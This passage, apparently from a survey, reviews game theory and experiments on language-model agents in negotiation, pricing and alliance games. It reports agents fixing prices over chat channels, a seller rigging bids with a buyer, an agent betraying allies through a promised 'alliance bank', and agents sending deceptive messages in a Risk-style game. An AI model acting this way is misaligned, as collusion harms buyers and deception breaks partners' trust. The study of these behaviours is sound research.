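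Sarker and colleagues built on these games in TASMAN, in which the same five parties repeatedly negotiate a package of five issues with four options each. A deal needs four of the five votes. One party, the adversary, secretly wants no deal. It can reject reasonable offers and propose things that others will oppose, as long as its public explanations fit its cover story. Every game contains at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the adversary. The researchers ran ten series for each condition, each with 20 games of up to 15 rounds.

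After every game, each agent scores how much it trusts each of the others, and only these scores carry over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of scoring: a statistical formula applied to the agent's observations, a fixed checklist of behaviour, and whatever criteria the model chooses. They also varied whether the agents received instructions on how to use the scores.

By the fifth game in the main setting, the agents correctly gave the adversary the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But the scores alone never raised the agreement rate significantly above that of agents without scores. With instructions added, agreement among agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast rose by 9 to 23 percentage points over the same baseline. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the adversary more accurately, but their agreement rose by at most 16 points.

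To find out whether the instructions helped agents form better trust scores or use them better, the researchers gave Grok agents with instructions the scores that Grok agents without instructions had formed. In groups with one honest party that bargained hard and three that were keener to settle, the agreement rate without any trust scores was 45.5%.

| How the agents scored trust | Scores alone | The same scores, plus instructions | Instructions from the start |
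|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | 35.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Fixed checklist | 37.0 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from using the same information better. In groups with two hard bargainers, however, the corresponding gains were only 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Instructions with random scores produced no significant gain in either setting, so the content of the scores mattered too.

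A deal could survive one rejection but not two, and many of the failures were near misses in which the adversary and one hard bargainer both rejected a deal that every honest party could have accepted. In the groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores, and in up to 48% of the Grok ones. The hard bargainer usually knew who the adversary was, but it recognized in only 0.8% of cases that this made its own vote decisive. One agent wrongly reasoned that the deal would fail "regardless of my vote" because the distrusted party would reject it.

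The adversary in TASMAN profits from disagreement among the honest parties, which makes it at least a *tertius gaudens*. The experiment can't show how much of that disagreement the adversary caused, because no games were run with only honest parties for comparison. A hard bargainer might have held out for better terms without provocation. The weakness also isn't universal. Without trust scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents still reached a deal in 94.5% of games despite the adversary, and they almost never accepted terms below their own minimum.

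Neither TASMAN nor PrincipalBench isolates divide-and-rule. Landeo and Spier come closest, because they varied whether the seller could discriminate and whether the buyers could talk, but their subjects were people. Repeating their experiment with language-model agents would test divide-and-rule directly, especially with an added condition in which the seller makes no offer.

### Defences

One defence is to require equal offers. If the seller in the example has to pay both customers whatever it pays one, buying them outright costs 18 again. Each customer can still fear that the other will sign, so the rule works better if the customers can also talk to each other, as Landeo and Spier found. The rule also has to cover hidden payments, or the seller can make both the same public offer and secretly pay one extra. A marketplace for AI agents could publish every offer, though that would also discourage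 harmless discounts.

Joint bargaining works even if the seller can discriminate. Two customers who appoint one agent to answer for both have a combined loss of 18, which exceeds the seller's maximum offer of 12. But two sellers who did the same would be a cartel, so protecting agents from division can conflict with preventing collusion.

A binding contract can achieve the same result while the customers continue to act separately. Suppose A and B agree that whoever signs with the seller must pay the other 9. If A signs alone, it loses 9 from the higher price and owes B another 9, so it would want 18 from the seller. If A expects B to sign, it can refuse at no cost, because B's payment makes up for the higher price. Neither customer then has reason to sign for a bribe of 9 or out of fear that the other will sign, and no money changes hands as long as both refuse. A promise to refuse from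 B alone would not help, because the seller could still pay A 9 and keep 3.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts of this kind, in which payments between players depend on what each one does. It also tested mediators, which play for any agent that delegates its decision and follow a plan that everyone can read in advance. Six models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Without contracts or mediators, the models captured 7% of the gain from full cooperation. They captured 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts, and both figures approached 100% in a simulation where models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

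The averages combine very different results for individual models. A contract can keep two agents together and still leave one with much less than its share. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain it would have had from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. The researchers say Claude was sometimes too nice.

Cobben and colleagues got a very different result for contracts. They described each arrangement in the scenario text and measured how often six models chose the best joint outcome. Without any of the arrangements, the models chose it 62% of the time. A mediator that sent each player a private recommendation raised that rate by 31 percentage points. Binding agreements on what to do raised it by only 3, and the effects of side payments and penalties fell in between.

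In some scenarios the agreements made things worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the worst outcome is a crash, which happens if neither swerves. Agreements raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight on. Even exchanging non-binding messages raised it to 26%. Like B's one-sided promise, these assurances gave an agent information about what the other would do without changing what it could gain by taking advantage. That may partly explain why the two studies differ, since Tewolde and colleagues' contracts attached payments to the agent's own actions.

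Neither study included an outsider that tried to bribe one of the players. Their results show how well contracts and mediators overcome the players' own temptation to be selfish, but such an outsider would respond to the contract by raising its offer, or approach one of the players before the contract existed.

A mediator is also a third agent, and it may have interests of its own. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's model, the mediator can pursue the general welfare or some other objective. One of their examples shows how much freedom this gives the mediator. Two companies have to choose a format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free-form language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each loses 2. A fair mediator tosses a coin to pick a format and recommends it to both, which gives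 each company an average of 4, and neither gains by disobeying.

But the companies would also do best to obey a mediator that recommended free-form language every time, so their willingness to follow it doesn't show that the mediator is impartial. Each company would pay up to 2 to have its own format recommended instead of the other's. If the mediator sold its recommendation to the higher bidder, the bidding would rise to about 2, leaving each company with 3 and the mediator with 2. The mediator would be practising divide-and-rule on the parties it was supposed to bring together, and they could stop it only by binding themselves to the coin toss.

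Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can take power from a party that did well without it, and can harm outsiders such as the suppliers of a tool that the mediator discourages. They suggest requiring that nobody end up worse off and that the mediator's reasoning be open to inspection. Cobben and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much such safeguards matter, because the scenarios describe the mediator as a trusted party. A plan that everyone can read, like the ones in *CoopEval*, prevents secret offers but not bias in the plan itself, so the agents also need a say in choosing it.

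## How collusion between two sellers harms or helps a third agent

When two sellers agree to keep prices up, their customers lose. A third seller outside the agreement usually gains, because it benefits from the higher price without limiting its own sales. Two small economic models show how large these effects can be, one in which sellers choose how much to produce and one in which they choose their prices.

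### Sellers who choose quantities

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in *Losses from Horizontal Merger* (1983) that firms can lose money by combining, while a firm they leave out makes more. They used Cournot's model of competition, in which each seller decides how much to produce and total output determines the price. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the other sellers produce R between them, a seller that produces q earns q(12 − R − q). This is highest when

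q = (12 − R)/2.

Three independent sellers each produce 3, since (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The price is 12 − 9 = 3, and each seller earns 9.

If two of them act as one, the market has in effect two sellers, and each produces 4, since (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The price rises to 4 and each side earns 16. The partners split their 16 and get 8 each, while the outsider keeps 16.

An extra unit from either partner lowers the price of everything both of them sell. Each ignored the other's loss when they were independent, but now they count it, so they cut their joint output from 6 to 4. The outsider then expands from 3 to 4, which undoes half of the cut. If it had stayed at 3, the partners would have produced 4.5 together and earned about 10.1 each, which is 1.1 more than before the pact. Because it expands, each partner earns 1 less than before.

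Buyers now pay 4 per unit instead of 3 and buy 8 units instead of 9. They lose 1 on each unit they still buy and about 0.5 on the unit they give up, for a total of about 8.5. The outsider is the only party that gains.

A larger pact does better for its members. With five independent sellers, each earns (12/6)² = 4. If four of them combine, the market again has two competitors earning 16 each. The four partners then get 4 each, the same as before the pact, while the fifth seller's profit quadruples.

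### Sellers who choose prices

Deneckere and Davidson, in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (1985), studied sellers who set prices for similar but not identical products. A seller who charges more than its rivals loses some of its customers to them, but not all. Suppose each seller's demand is 10, minus twice its own price, plus half the sum of the other two prices, and again there are no costs. If S is the sum of the others' prices, a seller charging p earns p(10 − 2p + S/2), which is highest when

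p = (10 + S/2)/4.

Three independent sellers each charge 10/3, or about 3.33. They sell 6.67 units each and earn 22.2.

Now let two of them choose a common price p to maximise their joint profit, while the outsider charges r. Each partner sells 10 − 1.5p + 0.5r, and the best prices for the two sides are

p = (10 + r/2)/3 and r = (10 + p)/4.

Solving these together gives p = 90/23, or about 3.91, and r = 80/23, or about 3.48. Each partner sells 5.87 units and earns about 23.0. The outsider sells 6.96 and earns about 24.2.

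The pact would be profitable here even if the outsider kept its price at 3.33, because the partners would then earn about 22.7 each. The outsider instead raises its own price, which sends some customers back to the partners and increases their gain. In the quantity model, by contrast, the outsider's response made the pact unprofitable. Buyers are worse off in both models, and in this one even customers who buy only from the outsider pay more than before.

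### Why each seller would rather be the outsider

The partners have to give up sales to raise the price, but the outsider does not. In the quantity model, each partner sells 2 units at a price of 4, and the outsider sells 4 units at the same price. In the price model, the partners charge more than the outsider but lose so many customers that they earn less. The table also shows the profit each seller would make if all three colluded.

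| Profit per seller | No pact | Partner in a pact of two | Outsider to a pact of two | All three collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity model | 9 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Price model | 22.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 25 |

When two sellers form a pact, the third seller's third-party advantage, compared with no pact, is 7 in the quantity model and about 2 in the price model. In the price model, a seller gains about 0.75 by forming a pact with one rival, but it would gain more if its two rivals formed one without it. If all three wait for the others to form a pact, none of them gains.

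Whether a seller earns more as the outsider to a pact of two or as a member of a pact of all three depends on the model. In the quantity model, it earns 16 as the outsider and 12 in the larger pact. In the price model, it earns 24.2 as the outsider and 25 in the larger pact, although it could earn 28.1 for a single round by secretly cutting its price from 5 to 3.75. Neither model explains what would stop such cheating. Stopping it requires repeated dealings and sellers that give enough weight to future profits.

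### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not send each other messages. In 42 runs of 300 periods each, they quickly reached prices above the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round). The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the 1.92 that a monopolist owning both firms would have charged. Because the market has only two sellers, the third agent is the buyer, who loses by paying more.

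In the pricing games that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight Claude agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic's account doesn't include the prices or profits, so we can't calculate how much the buyers lost.

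*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents. Each auction lasted eight rounds. Buyers submitted sealed bids, sellers submitted sealed asking prices, and the price of each trade was halfway between the matched bid and ask. If a buyer bids 93, for example, a seller that raises its ask from 50 to 70 raises the price from 71.5 to 81.5. The seller risks losing the sale to a rival with a lower ask, unless its rivals have agreed to raise their asks too.

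The agents had an optional chat channel and no instructions about what to use it for. Models from every major developer used it to fix prices in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum asks, and some took turns making the best sale. In one game, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that they had pushed prices from 66 to 83.

OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36%. o3 also took part as a trader and reached 51%. These scores are one model's judgement of what the agents wrote and don't measure how much the buyers overpaid.

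When some auctions blocked messages between sellers, the agents made pacts with buyers instead. A DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while the seller asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the others. The high bid and low ask presumably ensured that the auction matched them. The outsider here is a rival seller, which loses because the pact takes away a sale rather than raising the price.

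o3 gave this seller 10 out of 10 for illegality, which is debatable. A shop that wins a customer by offering a lower price than its rivals is competing, and the buyer is better off. The arrangement is collusive only if the rules require bids to be independent, for example so that every seller has a fair chance at each buyer. A high score could therefore mean that sellers had overcharged the buyers or that one of them had given a buyer a discount.

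### What an outside seller earns

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) comes close to measuring an outsider's profit. Five GPT-4 agents ran firms with 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of a market where total output determined the price. They chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In all three runs of 300 periods, the four larger firms ended up producing less than their Nash equilibrium output, and the smallest produced more. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above equilibrium. Every firm earned at least its equilibrium profit, and the smallest earned more than twice its equilibrium profit.

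The researchers then replaced the two largest firms' agents with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period's output. Prices fell almost to the equilibrium level, and the smallest firm no longer produced far more than its equilibrium output. Its advantage therefore seems to have depended on the larger firms' restraint. But the free rider was the smallest firm in every run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being small from the effect of being outside the pact. The evidence also comes from a few runs of a model from 2023.

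In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used newer models and sellers of equal size. Four firms set prices for 200 periods without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The agents ran on cheap models with reasoning off or at the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is each firm's share of the monopoly profit.

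In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek a score of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. When all four sellers ran on DeepSeek, their average score was only 0.24, so DeepSeek sellers did much better next to rivals that kept prices high. Gemini also earned less than Claude when the two shared a market. GPT-5 nano, whose prices never settled, was the only model that did worse than all the others.

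Lee links this pattern to a theory of price leadership by d'Aspremont and colleagues (1983), in which a cartel sets the price and the firms outside it earn more per unit because they don't restrict their output. Fish and colleagues had similarly found that when two selling agents had different prompts, the one that charged less earned more. Lee points out that a regulator who looks for the firm that led prices up will therefore find one that gained relatively little from doing so.

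Leading on price isn't always a sacrifice. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) describe pairs in which one agent sets a high price and the other learns to charge slightly less. The leader sometimes cuts its price briefly to win customers, then raises it again.

None of these experiments compares a seller's profit with and without a pact between two others. Lee's Gemini sellers had no agreement, and they behaved the same way whether or not anyone was following. A cleaner test would give a private channel to two of three identical sellers and record what the third earned with the channel open and closed. Anthropic's pricing game could run this test with only a small change.

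### Do matched prices amount to collusion?

Identical prices alone show very little about whether buyers are being harmed. If three sellers who each pay 10 for a product all charge 10.01, buyers are getting almost the best possible deal. If all three charge 15, their prices are still identical, but buyers pay 5 more than the product cost the sellers.

Both cases occur in Lee's markets. The four firms typically settled on identical prices. In about half of the DeepSeek markets, they settled near the competitive price, and in the rest, well above it. The agents called both outcomes tacit collusion. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers got stuck at a price of 3.00, which was far above the monopoly price and earned each of them less than half of its competitive profit. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

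In Anthropic's experiment, the agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices, which is price-fixing by any definition. The agents with only a public board may have been colluding tacitly, but penny-matching would also occur if they were competing hard. The missing price levels matter because they could help distinguish between these two explanations.

High prices can arise without collusion. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that simpler pricing algorithms can seem to collude when they have not explored enough alternatives. Bichler and colleagues found that two copies of UCB, a standard learning rule that does not consider how a rival will react, stayed near the highest allowed price when they played each other. Most of the other standard rules they tested ended up near the competitive price.

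Deshpande and Jacobson reply that GPT-4 could find the competitive outcome. It did so in all three runs against an opponent that always played the equilibrium strategy and all three against one that always gave the best response. In the five-firm market, 99.8% of the agents' investment decisions called for the maximum investment, and the agents stayed close to it. They also calculated that if all the agents had switched to best responses at any point, output would have returned to equilibrium within six steps. They conclude that the low output was deliberate.

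This makes simple incompetence less likely, but it doesn't prove intent. Finding the best response to one predictable opponent is easier than finding it against several that keep changing. The investment decision was also easy, because investing the maximum was nearly always right. The calculation shows that the competitive outcome was achievable, but it doesn't show that the agents knew how to achieve it.

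Tacit collusion depends on the expectation of retaliation, so better evidence would come from how sellers respond when a rival cuts its price. To test whether expecting retaliation affects prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a run, replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, and let it choose a price again. The new prices were higher by about 5% of the difference between cost and the monopoly price. Plans to undercut the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The expectation of a price war therefore helped keep prices up, but an effect of this size explains only part of the result.

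Lee's agents rarely retaliated. After period 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Retaliation this rare would not deter a seller that knew the odds. Prices in these markets seem to have stayed high mainly because most sellers stopped changing them, which is at least as consistent with inertia as with an agreement.

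The disagreement is partly about terminology. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, notes that antitrust law has traditionally required evidence of an intentional agreement, which is hard to find when no person made one and the agents never communicated.

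High prices hurt buyers whether or not they result from collusion. In Lee's experiment, sellers in the all-GPT markets charged an average of 2.62 and earned less than they would have by competing. This was not successful collusion, but it left consumers slightly worse off than a monopoly would have. Whether sellers colluded matters more for the remedy, because closing a private channel would not stop a program from setting prices badly.

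An outsider's profit can help distinguish a harmful pact between its rivals from a useful one. A pact that restricts sales tends to raise the outsider's profit, while partners who become more efficient tend to take business from the outsider, as the two small sellers did when they pooled their stock to win a large order. A higher profit doesn't prove that the rivals made a pact, because the outsider would also gain if they had drifted to a high price by accident.

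### Does the instruction to maximise profit produce the result?

The experimenters instructed all these agents to make money, so some critics may argue that the instructions caused the agents' behavior. This objection is strongest for the auction experiments, where the experimenters told each agent in its prompt that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. An agent with a wider role might have considered the law more carefully.

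One reply is that it is normal for a business to ask a pricing system to maximise profit, so the result would be worrying even if the instruction caused it. The instruction also does not require high prices, because a seller that cares only about the current round maximises its profit by undercutting. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent told to maximise only its immediate profit planned to price slightly below its more patient rival, which tried to avoid a price war.

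Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect how agents behave, though not always in the expected direction. Fish and colleagues compared a prompt that repeated the importance of profit with one that mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were substantially higher with the first. The researchers then changed the second prompt to say that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, which should have made collusion less attractive. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The researchers speculate that even an instruction to care less about the future made the agents think about it more.

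Different models can produce very different markets from the same prompt. In Lee's test of four models, markets where every seller used the same model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Mixing the models had no significant effect on average, but a market with one seller running each model scored 0.02 and left consumers almost as well off as under competition.

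Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. In their main setting, two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Agents that set a new price every period, after reading the full list of recent prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices once every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which feature was responsible. Still, an auditor who checks only the prompt and the model could miss what is keeping prices high.

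Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which adding a ban on collusion to the prompt did not reduce collusion on its own.

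## Which two agents combine, and whether the alliance holds

The pricing models assumed a pact between two particular sellers. Because all three sellers were identical, the models didn't determine which two would combine, or whether the third could lure one of them away. Both problems are easier to see in a simpler game, the three-player majority game, in which agents A, B and C have 100 to share. Any two can take all of it and split it however they like, leaving the third with nothing.

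### Why no division is safe

Let a, b and c be the three shares, which add up to 100. Two agents can both gain by breaking away together if they currently have less than 100 between them. A division that is safe from every pair would therefore have to satisfy

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100 and b + c ≥ 100.

Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the shares would have to total at least 150. Only 100 is available, so no such division exists. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members, and in this game it is empty. Even an equal three-way split fails, because any two agents can exclude the third and take 50 each.

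Here is one cycle of offers, starting from an even split between A and B:

| Offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to share equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C offers B 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A offers C 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B offers A 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The excluded agent has nothing to lose, so it can always get back into an alliance by offering one of the others more than it gets now. Smaller increases would also work, and the bidding would still never settle.

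B broke the first agreement to gain 10 and had nothing one step later, so an agent that looks ahead might reject C's offer. Because the core is empty, a better offer is possible whatever the agreement, but agents may have good reasons to refuse it.

C's share depends on whether A and B will ally with each other. If nothing can separate them, C gets nothing. If they are enemies and will never form a pair, the condition a + b ≥ 100 disappears. Since the shares total 100, the other two conditions then require b = 0 and a = 0, so C gets everything. A and B compete to ally with C, undercutting each other like two sellers facing one buyer until the winner keeps almost nothing.

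### Why a small party can be powerful

Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, so this is the majority game again despite the unequal votes.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures an agent's power by what it adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. In this example, the first party to join adds nothing, the second turns a losing group into a winning one, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two votes. A party's power depends on how often a group needs it to win, and here a large party can win by joining with either the small party or the other large one.

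If the large parties refuse to combine without the small one, its value rises to 2/3. By this measure, its third-party advantage from their refusal is 1/3 of the prize. But its power is fragile, because moving one of its two votes to a large party changes the totals to 50, 49 and 1. The party with 50 can still win with either partner, but the other two together now fall one vote short. The small party's value drops to 1/6, equal to that of the party with 49.

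### Caplow's prediction

In *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956), the sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to predict which pair will form, which the Shapley value doesn't do. He assumed that each member of a group of three wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger member controls a weaker one, and that partners add their strengths together. Each member therefore cares about its rank inside the coalition as well as whether the coalition wins.

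| Strengths | Pair that forms, according to Caplow | Pair that forms in the majority game |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal members | Any | Any |
| 40, 30, 30 | The two weaker members | Any |
| 49, 49, 2 | The weakest with either of the others | Any |
| 45, 35, 20 | The weakest with either of the others | Any |

If three members have strengths of 40, 30 and 30, the strongest would like a partner, but either of the others would be its subordinate. The two weaker members prefer to ally with each other, because they would be equals and together would control the strongest. If the strengths are 49, 49 and 2, each large member prefers to ally with the small one, which it can dominate, so weakness can be an advantage, as in the three-way duel.

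The agents in the majority game care only about their share of the prize, so once a pair is strong enough to win, extra strength makes no difference. Game theory therefore gives no reason to expect one pair over another. Caplow's theory predicts which pair will form, but not how its members will split the prize.

The two approaches would agree about the 49, 49 and 2 case if partners always divided the prize in proportion to their votes. A large party would get 96 by joining the small one and only 50 by joining its equal, so both large parties would court the small one. But the small party would get only 4, and the large party left with nothing would offer it more, perhaps 30. Caplow's prediction holds under such bidding only if the agents care about something other than the prize, or if a custom fixes the shares. Whether AI agents care about anything else depends on how they are rewarded.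 An agent whose principal rewards it only for its share of the prize has no obvious reason to care who leads the coalition.

### Which betrayals are credible

The core rules out an agreement if any group could do better, even if the members of that group would then betray one another. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a less demanding test in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria* (1987). A set of strategies is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no group can gain by a joint change that its members would stick to. A joint change doesn't count if one member, or a smaller group of members, could gain by breaking it in a way that passes the same test.

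Competition between the three price-setting sellers is stable against a joint price increase. They would all earn more by raising their prices together, but the increase isn't credible because any one of them could then gain by undercutting the others.

Suppose that in the majority game each agent simultaneously names a partner and a split, and a pair forms if two agents name each other and the same split. If A and B have named 50 each, B and C could both do better by switching together to 60 for B and 40 for C. Neither would break this new agreement, because B would get only 50 by going back to A and C would get nothing alone. The switch is therefore credible, so the even split between A and B does not hold.

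Every other split also fails, because the excluded agent can offer one partner slightly more and keep the rest. If no pair has formed, either one agent can accept an existing offer or two can agree on a new one. The majority game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium. However, the test leaves out A's next move. If A can respond by offering C 60, B's betrayal may turn out badly, even though neither B nor C would have broken their agreement without a new offer.

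### What makes an alliance last

Four conditions can keep A and B together at 50 each:

- They can make binding promises. C can never offer B more than 100, so B can gain at most 50 by leaving. A penalty of 50, which B would owe to A, removes the temptation.
- They expect to play again. Suppose C offers B the whole 100 once, and A and C then exclude B forever. B stays loyal if its discount factor is at least (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or 1/2. For a bribe of 60, 1/6 is enough.
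- They can see each other's moves. As with cheating in a cartel, slow detection raises the threshold, here from 0.5 to about 0.71 if A takes an extra round to notice.
- Neither has a better outside offer that will last. If C can credibly offer B 60 in every round, B gains by leaving however much it values the future.

The last condition explains why repetition protects a price-fixing pact better than an alliance in the majority game. A seller that undercuts its partner gains once and then faces a price war, whereas B can leave A for a permanently better deal. Punishment can still help. DeepMind's older project *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, which studies a game of alliances, reports that penalising broken promises helps keep agents honest.

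### So Long Sucker

Shapley also helped invent So Long Sucker, a game in which every alliance has to end. He developed it in 1950 with Mel Hausner, John Nash and Martin Shubik (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024). Four players each start with chips of their own colour, seven in Nash's version. A player places a chip on a pile and then, within certain limits, chooses who moves next. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards at least one chip and takes the next turn. A player who has no chips when their turn comes is out unless another player donates one. The last player remaining wins.

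Players can make deals in front of the others, but nothing enforces them. De Carufel and Jerade say players still need these deals, because a player can guarantee a capture only with someone's help. In their example, Yellow is low on chips, and Red proposes that Yellow play a blue chip on an empty pile and pass the turn to Red. Red would then capture another pile and return the yellow chip in it. Yellow has to act first and hope Red keeps its word. Once only two players remain, they have nobody to combine against, and De Carufel and Jerade work out winning strategies for that stage without any donations.

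Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents through 10,000 games of self-play on a version of the game without negotiation. They rewarded the agents for legal moves, with more for quick play. The agents' rewards levelled off after about 2,000 games, at roughly half of the maximum, while an agent that moved at random scored slightly below zero. The trained agents still made occasional illegal moves. These results show how well the agents learned the rules, but they show almost nothing about alliances.

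Language models can play games that include negotiation. In the self-published *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), four models played 146 games against each other. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of the shortest games and 70% of the longest. One of its methods was to offer to keep an ally's chips in an "alliance bank", promise to return them, and later declare the bank closed. In 16 further games among four copies of Gemini, the copies never mentioned the bank. They talked constantly about taking turns, and each won about a quarter of the games.

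The study also reports 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages, but this count doesn't measure whether the model's actions matched either one. The published results don't include the share of alliances that the players kept, so the copies' friendly talk is weak evidence that they were more loyal.

In 605 games that each had one member of the public playing against three models, the human won 88.4%. A model that captured a pile targeted another model 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it picked at random among the two other models and the human. The study concludes that the humans won because the models fought each other, which would make the human a *tertius gaudens*. The humans may also have been better players. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the same humans play against models that choose their targets at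 random.

People finished only about a tenth of the games they opened. The study argues that losing players didn't quit early, since nobody had been eliminated in 98% of the unfinished games in which the human had taken a turn. But a player can be losing long before anyone is eliminated.

### Promises made and promises kept

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a conquest game of the same name, based on Risk, which allows a more direct comparison between what agents agree to and what they do. Each of the four players had a secret objective to control two particular regions of the map. Players could see only the territories they held or bordered. Once per turn, a player could open a private negotiation of up to eight messages. Players could also send troops to an opponent, so they had more than promises to offer. No deal was binding, and only one player could win.

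In 82 games, one person faced three language-model agents. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with agents only. The figures for "reference agents" below are averages over six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
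| First offer accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the humans' deal rate as 73.5%, but either figure is well below the agents' rate. Humans also gave away less, promising troops 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the reference agents.

The original abstract of *Cooperate to Compete* describes humans as significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents, but the data support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap of about five points between humans and the reference agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The conference version's abstract narrows the claim to the best human players and the best model.

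Deceiving a partner is different from breaking a promise, because an agent can hide its objective and still do what it promised. Judging by the agents' private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the reference agents, yet it kept more of its agreements. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive where necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. The agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%.

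Telling agents to deal with a single partner raised the share of agreements kept to 77.0%. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings with the same partner make agents more reliable. That fits the theory, though the instruction itself may also encourage loyalty. These agents won 16.7% of their games, a drop that was not statistically significant.

The researchers also barred one agent from negotiating while its opponents could still make deals with each other, and its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Since each game can have only one winner, the average player should win about equally often whether everyone negotiates or nobody does, as long as similar numbers of games end with a winner. The 10-point drop is therefore a rough estimate of what an agent loses when only its opponents can form alliances.

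### Finding alliances in a conversation

Researchers have to decide which conversations produced an agreement before they can count broken agreements. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried to do this automatically for 140 online Diplomacy games between people. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then all submit their moves at once.

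The method first uses GPT-4o to list the places that two players mention. A smaller model, trained on Diplomacy games, then predicts each unit's move before and after the conversation, and a classifier uses the change to judge whether the players reached an agreement about that unit. On hand-labelled games, 63% of the agreements that the method flagged were real, and it found 48% of all real agreements. With GPT-4o alone, the figures were 26% and 47%.

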